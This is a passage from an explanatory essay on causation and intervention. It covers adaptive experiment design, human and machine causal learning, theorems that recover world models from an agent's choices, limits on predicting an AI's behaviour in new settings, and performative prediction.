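None of these conditions requires a person to act. If a worn spring in the barometer snaps and the needle drops, the fine weather that follows is still evidence that the needle doesn't cause storms. Scientists call such an event a *natural experiment*. If the wind ahead of a storm had knocked the needle down, the event would not qualify, because the falling pressure would have caused both the wind and the storm.

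Woodward's theory applies easily to causes that nobody can manipulate, such as the moon's effect on the tides or events in the very early universe, which was too hot for agents to exist. Menzies and Price had more trouble with such cases. They argued that it makes sense to say friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, because the plates resemble models that seismologists can manipulate. The encyclopedia objects that a small model can look like the real thing but leave out processes that matter at full size. So the model has to resemble the plates in causally important respects, which brings causation back into the definition.

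The moon is also a somewhat difficult case for Woodward. Anything massive enough to move it might also pull on the oceans directly, so a true intervention may be physically impossible. He answers that we can still use Newton's theory to work out what the tides would do if only the moon's pull changed.

### The circularity objection

Critics say both theories are circular. To manipulate something is to cause it to change, so an account of causation in terms of manipulation already contains the idea it is supposed to explain.

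Menzies and Price replied that people can learn what "bringing about" means from examples, just as a child learns "red" from seeing red things. Everyone has achieved one thing by doing another, and people can have this experience without having a concept of cause.

Woodward concedes that his conditions for an intervention are stated in causal terms and so do not reduce causation to something simpler. But an experimenter need not already know whether the needle affects storms to decide whether a process is an intervention on the needle. She needs to know what caused the process and what else it affects. She can therefore use what she knows about some causal relations to learn about others.

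In *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, Price (2014) gives a different reply from the one he gave with Menzies. He says he aims to explain why creatures like us came to think and talk about causes, not to analyse what causation is. A theorist can describe people's actions in causal terms without circularity, as long as people could perform those actions before they had the terms. He also explains that by the experience of acting, he and Menzies meant having acted, just as an advertisement for someone with teaching experience asks for a person who has taught, not one who has watched lessons.

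*Old Problems for the Agency Theory of Causal Discourse* (2018) objects that the link with agency can't fully explain when people use causal language. Even if Price is right, his theory is about where the idea of causation comes from. A person who has the idea can apply it to experiments that someone else ran or that happened by accident.

Acting does have the practical advantage of making interventions easier to recognise. Someone who moves a barometer's needle according to a coin toss knows that air pressure didn't cause the movement, while an onlooker who sees the needle drop has to find out why.

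An agent's actions do not automatically count as interventions. Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, points out that the usual causal frameworks give no guidance on which of an agent's behaviours do. His example is a robot arm that arranges dominoes. A single motor command does not set any meaningful variable, so the robot needs skills such as removing one domino without disturbing the rest. If the robot can use two skills in either order with the same result, that is a sign that they act on separate mechanisms. If two skills set the same variable, the later one overrides the earlier.

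### Choosing experiments one at a time

Choosing each experiment after seeing the last can save a great deal of work. Suppose 15 clerks sit in a row. Every morning one of them, the source, tosses a fair coin and writes down the result. Each of the others copies the entry of the neighbour on the source's side, with a 10% chance of error. An investigator knows all this except who the source is. Past entries cannot tell her, because they have the same probabilities whoever it is, just as the table of the two coins was the same whichever coin copied the other. (If the clerks never made mistakes, the entries would not even reveal who sits next to whom, since Emadi shows that every possible tree of copying would produce the same records.)

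In each experiment, the investigator replaces one clerk's entry on enough mornings to see which other entries change. She starts with clerk 8. If the entries on both sides change, clerk 8 is the source. If only those on the right change, the source is on the left, among clerks 1 to 7. In that case she tries clerk 4 next, which leaves at most three candidates, and then the middle one of those. If that clerk is not the source either, the result shows which of the other two is, so three experiments are always enough.

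Suppose she has to list all her experiments in advance. If the source is clerk 4, clerk 5 copies clerk 4, and if the source is clerk 5, clerk 4 copies clerk 5. Everyone else copies the same neighbour in both cases, so only an experiment on clerk 4 or clerk 5 can distinguish the two cases. The same is true of every neighbouring pair, so the list has to include at least one clerk from each pair. The shortest such list contains the seven even-numbered clerks.

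Choo and Shiragur (2023), in *Adaptivity Complexity for Causal Graph Discovery*, also study plans that fall between these extremes, in which the investigator runs experiments in batches and sees the results after each batch. With two batches, she can test some evenly spaced clerks and then every second clerk in the gap that contains the source. The largest number of experiments she could need is:

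| Clerks | One at a time | Two batches | All fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 1,023 | 9 | 44 | 511 |

For 1,023 clerks, each of the two batches could contain 22 experiments. More generally, Choo and Shiragur prove that the number of experiments for a chain of n variables grows in proportion to n with a fixed plan, to the square root of n with two batches, and to the logarithm of n with enough batches.

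A plan that uses fewer experiments can take longer. If each experiment takes a month and a laboratory can run any number at once, the fixed plan for 1,023 clerks takes one month, the two-batch plan takes two, and the one-at-a-time plan may take nine. Choo and Shiragur give this as a reason to study plans with few batches. They also note that a single experiment can confirm a correct guess about the source, so an investigator with good background knowledge may need very few experiments.

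### When adaptive choice does not help

The clerks are an unusually favourable case because every result rules out everyone on one side. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) consider an investigator who starts out knowing nothing about how N variables are connected. They assume that there are no hidden common causes, feedback loops or sample selection bias, and that the investigator has enough data to know exactly which variables are independent.

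Randomising a variable can show what it influences but not what influences it, because the experiment cuts it off from its usual causes. To be sure how two variables are related, an investigator therefore needs one experiment that randomises only one of them and a second that randomises only the other variable or neither. If she can randomise one variable per experiment, N − 1 experiments are always enough to find the causal relations among N variables when N is greater than two.

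Choosing adaptively cannot improve this worst case. Suppose every pair of variables has a direct causal link, and the investigator happens to intervene first on the variable that all the others influence. She learns that it influences nothing, which doesn't help her order the others. If she is equally unlucky each time, she has to repeat this until only one variable remains.

Randomising several variables at once helps much more. For 16 variables, the investigator can number them from 0 to 15 in four-digit binary. In the first experiment she independently randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, in the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables, at least one of the four experiments randomises one and not the other. A round of observation without intervention completes the tests, for a total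 of five, compared with 15 when she randomises one variable at a time. In general, log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough, and in the worst case (rounding down if the logarithm is not a whole number) no fewer will do. She can fix the whole plan in advance.

Choosing interventions adaptively can reduce the number of experiments needed, and how much it does so depends on the causal structure and on what the investigator can manipulate. *Sample Efficient Bayesian Learning of Causal Graphs from Interventions* (2024) reports that adaptive methods usually need fewer interventions than fixed ones, though the worst case is no better.

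Even randomly chosen interventions can work well. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) studies an investigator who intervenes on randomly selected variables, one at a time. It assumes that each intervention noticeably changes the variables downstream. The expected number of causal links she gets backwards grows at most linearly with the number of variables. In a dense random graph, the total number of links grows with the square of the number of variables, so the share she gets backwards shrinks toward zero. The share need not shrink in a sparse graph, because the total there grows only linearly.

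### Acting and watching

A bystander who sees all of an investigator's experiments and results has the same data as the investigator. Psychologists have tested whether animals and people in the bystander's position learn as much.

The most famous of these experiments is Richard Held and Alan Hein's *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963). They used ten pairs of kittens that had spent most of their lives in the dark. In a lighted, patterned enclosure, one kitten of each pair walked around in a harness, and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Only the kittens that had walked later reached out with their paws as a surface came closer, blinked at approaching objects and avoided an apparent drop.

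What a passenger kitten saw did not depend on its own steps, so it had no data on what its steps would do. The experiment is good evidence that kittens have to move themselves to learn to guide their movements by sight. It is much weaker evidence that an animal has to act to learn how one outside event causes another.

In *Inferring Causal Networks from Observations and Interventions* (2003), Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested causal learning more directly by asking people to work out how the members of a small network influenced one another. In one version, the members were aliens who could read each other's minds. Participants had some success from observation alone and did substantially better after intervening themselves. This improvement does not show that it matters who intervenes, because interventions provide information that observation does not.

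David Lagnado and Steven Sloman tried to separate these explanations in *The Advantage of Timely Intervention* (2004). In four experiments, participants learned about a causal chain by watching it or by intervening, then chose the model they thought had most likely produced the data. Those who intervened chose correctly more often. Two of the experiments indicated that differences in the available information did not explain the advantage, and another suggested that timing did. When people do something and a change follows, they take their action to be the likely cause, but someone who only watches a set of events appear has no such clue to their order.

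*The Importance of Decision Making in Causal Learning from Interventions* (2006), by David Sobel and Tamar Kushnir, reports that people learned better from interventions they had chosen themselves than from watching another learner intervene or from carrying out interventions the experimenters had chosen. In a third experiment, the disadvantage of watching was smaller when the order of the interventions made the reasons for them easier to follow.

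This suggests that choosing an intervention, and not just carrying it out, affects how well people learn. A likely reason is that people choose interventions to test their current idea, whereas a bystander may be thinking about a different one when the result arrives. This is a limitation of human memory and attention. An ideal Bayesian learner who knew which variables someone had set, and that the choices depended only on earlier results, would draw the same conclusions from the data whoever had made the choices.

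### Learning to experiment from records

The participants in these studies had all been acting on the world since infancy. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a system without such experience could learn how to experiment from records alone. They compared such a system to someone who learns about past experiments from a textbook and then successfully runs new ones.

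Their simplest test used five variables, A to E, with a new causal graph in each episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn to 4 or −4 and measured how the others changed. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention to achieve it. A neural network learned to predict the expert's actions from records of many episodes, but did not act during training.

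The researchers left out of the training records every graph in which D influenced E, even indirectly. In the test, the network chose its own actions in graphs where E depended mainly on D or on variables that influenced E through D. It experimented on the variables, found the new connection and used it to earn close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value or relying on correlations.

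A larger version had ten variables, and a cue marked five of them as relevant. The network learned to set each relevant variable once and leave the others alone. It did this even for sets of five on which its training had included no experiments.

These results are consistent with the prize-or-frog problem because the two experts differ in what they know. The prize-or-frog expert knew where the prize was, and a model trained on its records was deluded about its own choices. Here, the expert begins each episode without knowing the graph and learns about it only from results that the network can see too, so the expert's actions contain no hidden information. An imitator that reproduces the expert's experiments can therefore obtain everything it needs to choose as the expert would.

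Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. In a text game, the model had to find out whether a unique colour, a unique shape or a unique texture earned the reward. It could change one feature of an object, pick that object and see whether it earned a reward. After three experiments, it had to choose among objects that were each unique in a different way. The prompt contained four example games, in which the rewarded feature was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could still succeed when the third feature was rewarded, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

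Explanations helped other systems even when the data alone could not identify the right answer. In one set of records, every rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture. Networks that also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape when no object was unique in all three features, and explanations about texture likewise led networks to choose by texture. Whoever wrote the explanations supplied the missing information, because they already knew which feature was supposed to matter.

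Pearl argued that a system that only fits the data it receives cannot get beyond association, the lowest of his three levels. Lampinen and colleagues reply that data a learner receives passively may still contain interventions. The results of an experiment are still interventional data for someone who reads about the experiment instead of running it. This is right, and compatible with the hierarchy theorem, which concerns data from a system in which nobody intervenes. Text on the internet includes many accounts of experiments, repairs and debugging sessions, often with explanations of what happened.

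The results therefore refute the claim that a learner must have made its own interventions before it can experiment successfully. But they do not show that a learner can do without interventions. The training records for the five-variable test contained many interventions, and follow-up tests showed that the network also had to intervene in each new graph, since observing it was not enough.

These results also provide little evidence about whether a system can learn from records to choose each experiment based on the result of the last. The expert in the five-variable test went through the variables in a fixed order from a random starting point, and only its final choice depended on what it had found. The experiments in Chinchilla's examples always tested colour, then shape, then texture, and this fixed order was important. A network could in principle learn the investigator's method for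 finding the source among the clerks, because each of her choices depends only on results that would appear in the records, but none of these tests involved that kind of method.

Lampinen and colleagues stress that they do not consider passive learning as good as active learning. They expect systems that also train on their own actions to develop more reliable strategies. Their causal graphs were small and had no feedback loops, and the range of possible experiments was narrow.

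### Agents that look for causes

Some newer systems earn a reward for looking for causes. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built for environments in which causal links depend on the situation. For example, pushing a door opens it only if it is unlocked. An agent that pooled all its experience into one causal graph would miss this difference, so this agent learns several graphs and when each applies.

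The agent assigns a probability to every possible link and earns a reward for intervening where it is uncertain whether links exist. A link with a probability of 0.5 adds 1 bit to the reward, while one with a probability of 0.99 adds only 0.08 bits. The agent tests links by setting one variable and checking whether this changes the probabilities of the others. Active inference gives an agent a similar incentive to intervene where it is uncertain.

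Zhao and colleagues measured how accurately the agent predicted unfamiliar states in a simulated environment, with and without these tests:

| Causal structure | Noisy variables | Accuracy with tests | Accuracy without tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 2 | 63.2% | 48.3% |
| Fork | 4 | 50.5% | 43.5% |
| Fork | 6 | 50.0% | 46.5% |
| Chain | 2 | 52.0% | 50.4% |
| Chain | 4 | 49.8% | 50.6% |
| Chain | 6 | 49.7% | 48.7% |

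The tests helped considerably in the fork with two noisy variables, although the margins of error on those two scores were wide (±14 and ±8 percentage points). The tests made almost no difference in the chain.

This comparison measures the benefit of testing links by intervention, not the benefit of choosing the tests well. The agent's reward adds up the uncertainty of all the links in its current situation, so it leads the agent to situations it doesn't understand but doesn't favour one variable over another once the agent is there. For the investigator with the clerks, the choice of variables determined whether nine experiments were needed or 511. To measure how well an agent chooses variables, one could give it and an agent that picks them at random the same number of interventions, and compare the causal graphs they recover.

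## Whether acting well requires a model of causes

Finding out what causes what takes experiments, assumptions or both, so an agent would save much effort if it could act well without knowing. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it could. He held that the world is its own best model, and that a robot that keeps sensing its surroundings and reacting to them does not need to represent them internally. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) say in *General agents contain world models* that later developments have largely supported his view. *Model-free* agents learn which actions work without building an explicit model of their environment, and some can now handle a wide range of tasks.

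A much-cited theorem from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, supports the view that acting well requires a model. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed to prove that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to the system it regulates, meaning that the two have matching structures.

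### The good regulator theorem

The good regulator theorem concerns a system in state S, a regulator that responds to S with R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* gives the example of a thermostat that measures random changes in the outside temperature and responds to them. A regulator counts as good if it minimises the entropy of Z, making the outcome as predictable as possible.

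Suppose in some state the regulator chooses at random between two responses that lead to different outcomes. It could make Z more predictable by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common. The best regulators therefore produce only one outcome in each state. They may still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome, but this adds complexity for no benefit. Without this random choice, the response is a fixed function of S, and Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

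The function can be trivial. If closing the shutters keeps a room at 20 degrees in any weather, the best regulator always closes them, and its behaviour contains no information about the weather. By the theorem's criterion, a regulator that holds the room at a steady 50 degrees is also as good as one that holds it at 20. John Wentworth, quoted in *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, says the theorem's original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen". *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) states that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

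Others have tried to repair the result. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* allows outcomes that depend partly on chance. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) instead changes what it means to have a model. It starts with a set of acceptable combinations of the agent's internal state and the environment's state, and a good regulator keeps the pair within that set. An observer can then interpret each internal state as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that may accompany it. Every good regulator has beliefs in this sense, but they can be very crude. A permanently closed shutter, for example, has only one internal state, so it has one belief that never changes. The model used in the interpretation also need not match the true environment.

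None of these versions shows that a regulator can predict what would happen if conditions changed. A thermostat keeps a room comfortable by reacting to the temperature, as Brooks would expect, and fails only when someone replaces the heater with a cooling unit. An agent may therefore need a causal model to cope with changes, even if it can do without one while conditions stay the same.

### Adapting to known changes

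Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a theorem of this kind. They describe a change in conditions, or *shift*, as an intervention on the data-generating process. An agent adapts to a shift if, once it knows what has changed, it chooses a policy whose expected utility falls short of the best achievable by at most δ. This shortfall is the agent's *regret*. The agent gets no practice under the new conditions. Richens and Everitt compare it to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had an unfamiliar treatment, and who cannot experiment with random decisions.

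The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not influence the variables that its utility depends on, as when someone bets on a race.
- The best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment, so no single policy is best everywhere.
- The agent adapts to every shift that sets or transforms variables without regard to the values of other variables, and to random mixtures of such shifts.
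- The observer knows the utility function and which variables make up the environment, including all common causes.

For almost all such tasks, an observer who knows the agent's policy under every shift can work out the causal graph and probabilities of all the variables that influence utility, including variables the agent never sees. The result is exact if the agent has no regret, and for small regret the error grows in proportion to it.

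The two coins from the first section show how the proof works. Coin Y agrees with coin X 90% of the time, and an observer wants to know whether X causes Y. The observer offers an agent a choice between $30 and a ticket that pays $100 if Y comes up 1. Before the agent chooses, it learns that a machine will set X to 1 with probability q and will otherwise set Y to 0. The ticket is then worth

$100 × q × P(Y=1 | do(X=1)),

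so the agent should switch from the cash to the ticket when q reaches 0.3 / P(Y=1 | do(X=1)). If X causes Y, this probability is 0.9 and the agent switches at q = 0.33. Otherwise it is 0.5 and the agent switches at q = 0.6. The observer can therefore find the effect of setting X by raising q and watching for the switch, without asking the agent for a probability. If the payoffs also depended on X, the same method would give the effect of setting Y. With more variables, the observer starts with those that affect utility directly and works back to their causes.

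An agent whose choices may cost it up to $3 could switch anywhere between 0.30 and 0.37 in the first case, and between 0.54 and 0.66 in the second. The observer's estimate could be off by as much as 0.1, but the observer could still tell the two cases apart. With a regret of up to $10, the ranges would overlap. This illustrates why Richens and Everitt can recover only the stronger causal links from less competent agents.

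They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. Learning to adapt to shifts therefore includes what they call a hidden causal discovery problem. A learner with only the table of the two coins can't reliably choose well between the ticket and the cash.

The theorem makes a strong assumption, that the agent can adapt to interventions on every variable. Richens and colleagues themselves later wrote that assuming good performance under interventions amounts to assuming a causal world model. This makes the theorem less surprising, but it still shows that a single kind of choice can encode the relations among many variables.

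The theorem is also compatible with Brooks's approach. A learner that can practise after each change does not need a causal model beforehand, because it can learn what it is missing from the new conditions. In effect, it uses the world in place of a model. This works for a robot that can bump into things without serious harm, but not for the doctor on the new ward, whose mistakes while learning could harm patients.

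In 2025, Ceriscioli and Mohan relaxed some of the theorem's assumptions, extending it to decisions that influence the environment. Their 2026 paper, *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, considers a planner that sees only part of its environment and does not know which shift has occurred. The planner tracks the joint probability of each hidden state and each possible shift, and updates it after every observation. They prove that the value of the best plan remains a piecewise linear and convex function of these probabilities, a property that standard planning algorithms rely on. This shows how a causal model can help such a planner, but it does not show that the planner must have one.

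### Recovering a world model from choices

Richens and colleagues ask what an agent must know to pursue many goals in a single environment. The environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and the agent can fully observe the current state. A *world model* here is an estimate of the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, for every a, s and s′.

A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. The number of sub-goals in a sequence is its *depth*. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to a given depth, its chance of reaching the goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

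The method for extracting the world model uses either-or goals. Suppose that a robot's pull opens a jammed drawer with probability 0.3, and that the robot can always shut the drawer and try again. An observer who does not know this probability gives the robot a choice. It can press a red button and then try to open the drawer at most k times in ten pulls, or press a green button and then try to open it more than k times. The robot commits itself by pressing a button and has no influence on how many of the pulls succeed, so it should choose the likelier result:

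| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Green |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Green |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Red |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Red |

The robot switches to red when k reaches 3, so the observer estimates the probability as 3/10. A robot with a 10% failure rate would switch at the same point, because choosing red at k = 2 would reduce its chance of success from 62% to 38%.

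Each pull adds two sub-goals and the button adds one, so m pulls make a goal of depth 2m + 1. For an agent that can handle goals up to depth n, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate of a transition probability p is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a common and a rare transition, the bound is:

| Depth | Failure rate | Largest error if p = 0.5 | Largest error if p = 0.001 |
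|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 10% | 0.105 | 0.0067 |
| 5,001 | 10% | 0.011 | 0.0007 |
| 51 | 90% | 0.316 | 0.0200 |
| 5,001 | 90% | 0.032 | 0.0020 |

Even an agent that often fails must encode accurate probabilities if its goals are long enough. But with goals of depth 51, an agent with a 10% failure rate can treat an event with a probability of 0.001 as if it never happens.

The either-or goals are bets on p, so an agent unsurprisingly has to encode p to choose well among them. They are also unlike most practical tasks, since a goal of depth 5,001 requires 2,500 pulls on the same drawer. Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of tasks would also be enough to recover a world model. It is not yet known how much of a world model could be recovered from the tasks people usually give agents.

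For their experiment, they generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps. They used simpler goals, in which the agent commits itself to a run of successes or a run of failures. If p is 0.8, for example, ten successes in a row (11%) are less likely than one failure (20%) but more likely than two failures in a row (4%). The agent's choice changes between one failure and two, so the observer solves p¹⁰ = (1 − p)^1.5 and gets an estimate of 0.79. The average errors in the recovered probabilities included:

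| Steps of training | Maximum depth 10 | Maximum depth 50 | Maximum depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee, but the method still recovered fairly accurate probabilities from the better-trained agents. Increasing the depth from 50 to 600 helped little, presumably because most of the remaining error came from what the agents had learned. All the agents planned with an explicit world model, which the extraction method could not access. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from an agent that has one, but it does not test whether model-free agents acquire one.

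### Agents with only immediate goals

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals all concern the next step need not reveal anything about the size of any transition probability, even if it pursues those goals optimally. Suppose two buttons each open a door with the same probability. An agent that wants the door open at once can press either, whether that probability is 1% or 99%. More generally, such an agent needs to know only which action gives the best chance of each result.

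Similarly, the clinic's planner needs to know only that treatment 0 would cure more patients than treatment 1. This is causal knowledge, but far less than a full model, and a planner could even choose the better treatment by luck. How much an agent has to know therefore depends on the range of goals and changes it can handle, and success at one task may require very little knowledge.

### What the policy contains

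The extraction theorem assumes that the environment's probabilities never change and that the agent sees the whole environment. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent that sees only part of its environment would have to learn about the rest.

They also stress that the theorem shows only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it. An enormous printed table could list the best action for every goal and every history. An observer could find the drawer's probability by looking up the either-or goals, although nothing in the table predicts what a pull will do. The theorem is therefore compatible with Brooks's claim that intelligent behaviour does not require explicit representations. But it does imply that a model-free agent that handles long goals must still have learned how its environment works.

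To find out whether a system uses a model, researchers have to look inside it. A 2022 study by Li and colleagues examined a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board in its internal activity. When the researchers altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike those in its training data. This is evidence that the network used the representation, but a representation of the current position is not a model of how actions change it.

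A world model in this sense also leaves out some causal relations. Suppose one of an agent's actions tosses the two coins, X and Y. The agent can pursue any goal about how they land if it knows the probabilities of the four possible pairs. It does not need to know whether Y copies X or X copies Y. That would matter only if someone set one coin by hand. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

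A learner that estimates transition probabilities from records must also account for confounders, as in the prize-or-frog problem. Kori and Russo (2026) note in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* that such estimates show the effects of actions if, for instance, whoever produced the records chose the actions at random.

### One model, opposite goals

Even a perfect world model does not determine what an agent will do. In the clinic, a doctor who wants the patients to recover will choose treatment 0, and a poisoner who wants them to stay ill will choose treatment 1. A statistician with the same model may not want to treat anyone. Richens and Everitt's converse result shows this more generally, since an agent can use a causal model to find good policies for any utility function over the model's variables.

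Adding a goal to a world model determines which policies are best, but someone still has to find one. The rules of Go are an exact world model, and the goal is to win, yet building a program that plays better than the best human players took decades of research.

Richens and colleagues relate their method to two older ones. Planning starts with a model and a goal and derives a policy. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with a model and a policy and infers the goal. Their method starts with a policy and its goals and recovers the model. An observer who has only the policy may be unable to infer the goal or the model. In the prize-or-frog problem, a player who always opens box 1 may want the prize and believe it is there, or may want the frog and believe the prize is in box 2.

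### Predicting an agent in a new setting

Knowing the goal is not enough to predict what an agent will do when conditions change. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments. It wants patients to recover, and it knows exactly how well each treatment works and what blood pressure patients have under it. Its developers consider using it for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. Two causal models fit everything the AI has done and seen so far:

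| | Treatment 0, now | Treatment 1, now | Treatment 0, with second drug | Treatment 1, with second drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 40% recover | 60% recover | 20% recover | 80% recover |
| Second model | 40% recover | 60% recover | 80% recover | 40% recover |

At present, the AI chooses treatment 1 under either model, so its past behaviour does not show which model it has. With the second drug, it would still choose treatment 1 under the first model but would switch to treatment 0 under the second model.

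The reason is that only 40% of patients have good blood pressure without the second drug. Among these patients, treatment 1 works for everyone and treatment 0 works for half. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond if their blood pressure were good, so the AI could believe anything about them. It might expect treatment 1 to work for between 40% and 100% of all patients on the second drug, and treatment 0 for between 20% and 80%. These ranges overlap, so an observer can't rule out either choice. If 90% of patients already had good blood pressure, and the treatments worked at the same rates among them, the ranges would be 90% to 100% and 45% to 55%. The observer could then be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0.

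Bellot and colleagues prove that such bounds are exact when the new condition fixes variables at known values. If the AI knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not how, no amount of data about its past behaviour can rule out any choice. Past behaviour also cannot show whether the AI believes its decisions are fair, meaning that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group.

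All of this assumes that the AI chooses the best action according to its model and that the observer knows its goal. The bounds are looser if the AI pursues a substitute for the recorded outcome. In the example, treatment 1 could be worse than treatment 0 by at most 40 percentage points according to the AI's model. If the observer knows only that the AI counts at least 90% of recorded recoveries as successes, this maximum rises to 64 points. If the observer knows nothing about how the substitute relates to the recorded outcome, it rises to 100.

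These results do not contradict the extraction theorems, which use an agent's choices for many goals or under many shifts. Recovering the transition probabilities would not help here, because the two models agree on what each treatment does in the original setting. Knowledge of the causal structure can narrow the range of possible choices, and so can records from settings where someone has changed the relevant variables. Without either, the developers would have to test the AI on patients, preferably simulated, who take the second drug.

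## Whether a predictor becomes an agent when its predictions change the world

Publishing a prediction about people may change what they do. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton gave the best-known example, in which a rumour spreads in 1932 that a sound bank can't pay its debts, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. Merton defined a *self-fulfilling prophecy* as a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. He also mentioned the opposite, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so that it fails to come true. Neither happens in astronomy, since forecasting the return of Halley's comet doesn't change its orbit. Later writers rediscovered the idea under names such as the "Oedipus effect", according to the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009).

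A self-fulfilling prophecy produces records that seem to support it. In Merton's main example, white trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. The excluded workers had few other ways to find a job, so thousands accepted work from employers whose staff were on strike, and the unionists saw this as proof of their claim. When unions in some industries began to admit Black workers, in effect running an experiment, strikebreaking by Black workers almost disappeared in those industries, and Merton concluded that the exclusion had caused it.

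### Stable and optimal forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) formalized the idea for machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is *performative* when announcing it changes the distribution of the outcome it predicts. For example, a lender that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. For a predictive model with parameters θ, D(θ) is the distribution of the data that appear once people act on the model's predictions. Perdomo and colleagues note that D(θ) can be seen as an interventional distribution, the result of do(θ). They assume that releasing the same model at different times always has the same effect.

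They measure a model by its *performative risk*, its expected loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[loss of θ on data from D(θ)].

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data it would itself bring about. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower expected loss on the data that the stable model brings about.

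Suppose a program announces a probability q that there will be a run on a bank this month, and the announcement makes a run happen with probability r = 0.1 + 0.6q. The expected squared error of the forecast is

r(1 − r) + (r − q)².

The first term measures how unpredictable the run is, and the second how far the forecast is from the true probability.

| Forecast q | Chance of a run | Unpredictability | Miscalibration | Expected squared error |
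|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Suppose the program starts by announcing 0, and its developers regularly refit it to announce how often runs have happened since the last refit. Runs happen 10% of the time at first, so the next forecast is 0.1. That forecast raises the frequency to 16%, and the forecasts after that are 0.16, 0.196 and 0.218. Each refit closes 40% of the remaining gap to 0.25. A forecast of 0.25 is stable because it is *calibrated*, meaning that runs happen as often as it implies. Its expected squared error is 0.1875.

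A developer who tried many forecasts and kept the one with the lowest error after the announcement would choose 0. This forecast is slightly miscalibrated, since runs still happen 10% of the time. But its expected error is only 0.1, because it keeps depositors calm and calm depositors are easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a single stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data do not respond too strongly to the model. In the bank example, raising q by one percentage point must raise the chance of a run by less than one point. Otherwise there may be no stable forecast. Suppose the authorities rescue the bank whenever the forecast is 0.5 or more, and a run is certain if they don't. Refitting then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the definition of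 stability to mixtures of models, which helps in such cases. A program that announced 0.49 or 0.51 at random would have an average squared error of 0.26, while the best single forecast on the same data would have an error of 0.25.

A further theorem shows that stable and optimal models are close together if the data respond only weakly. In the bank example, it guarantees only that the two forecasts are within 0.6 of each other. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that refitting can even converge to the model with the highest performative risk. This happens at the bank if the baseline chance of a run is 0.2 instead of 0.1:

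| Baseline chance | Refitting settles at | Error | Best-scoring forecast | Chance of a run after it | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 or 1 | 20% or 80% | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 1 | 90% | 0.1 |

Choosing the best-scoring forecast happens to protect the bank when the baseline is 0.1, but nearly guarantees a run when it is 0.3. At 0.2, a forecast that calms depositors scores as well as one that frightens them.

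### Influence and the choice of influence

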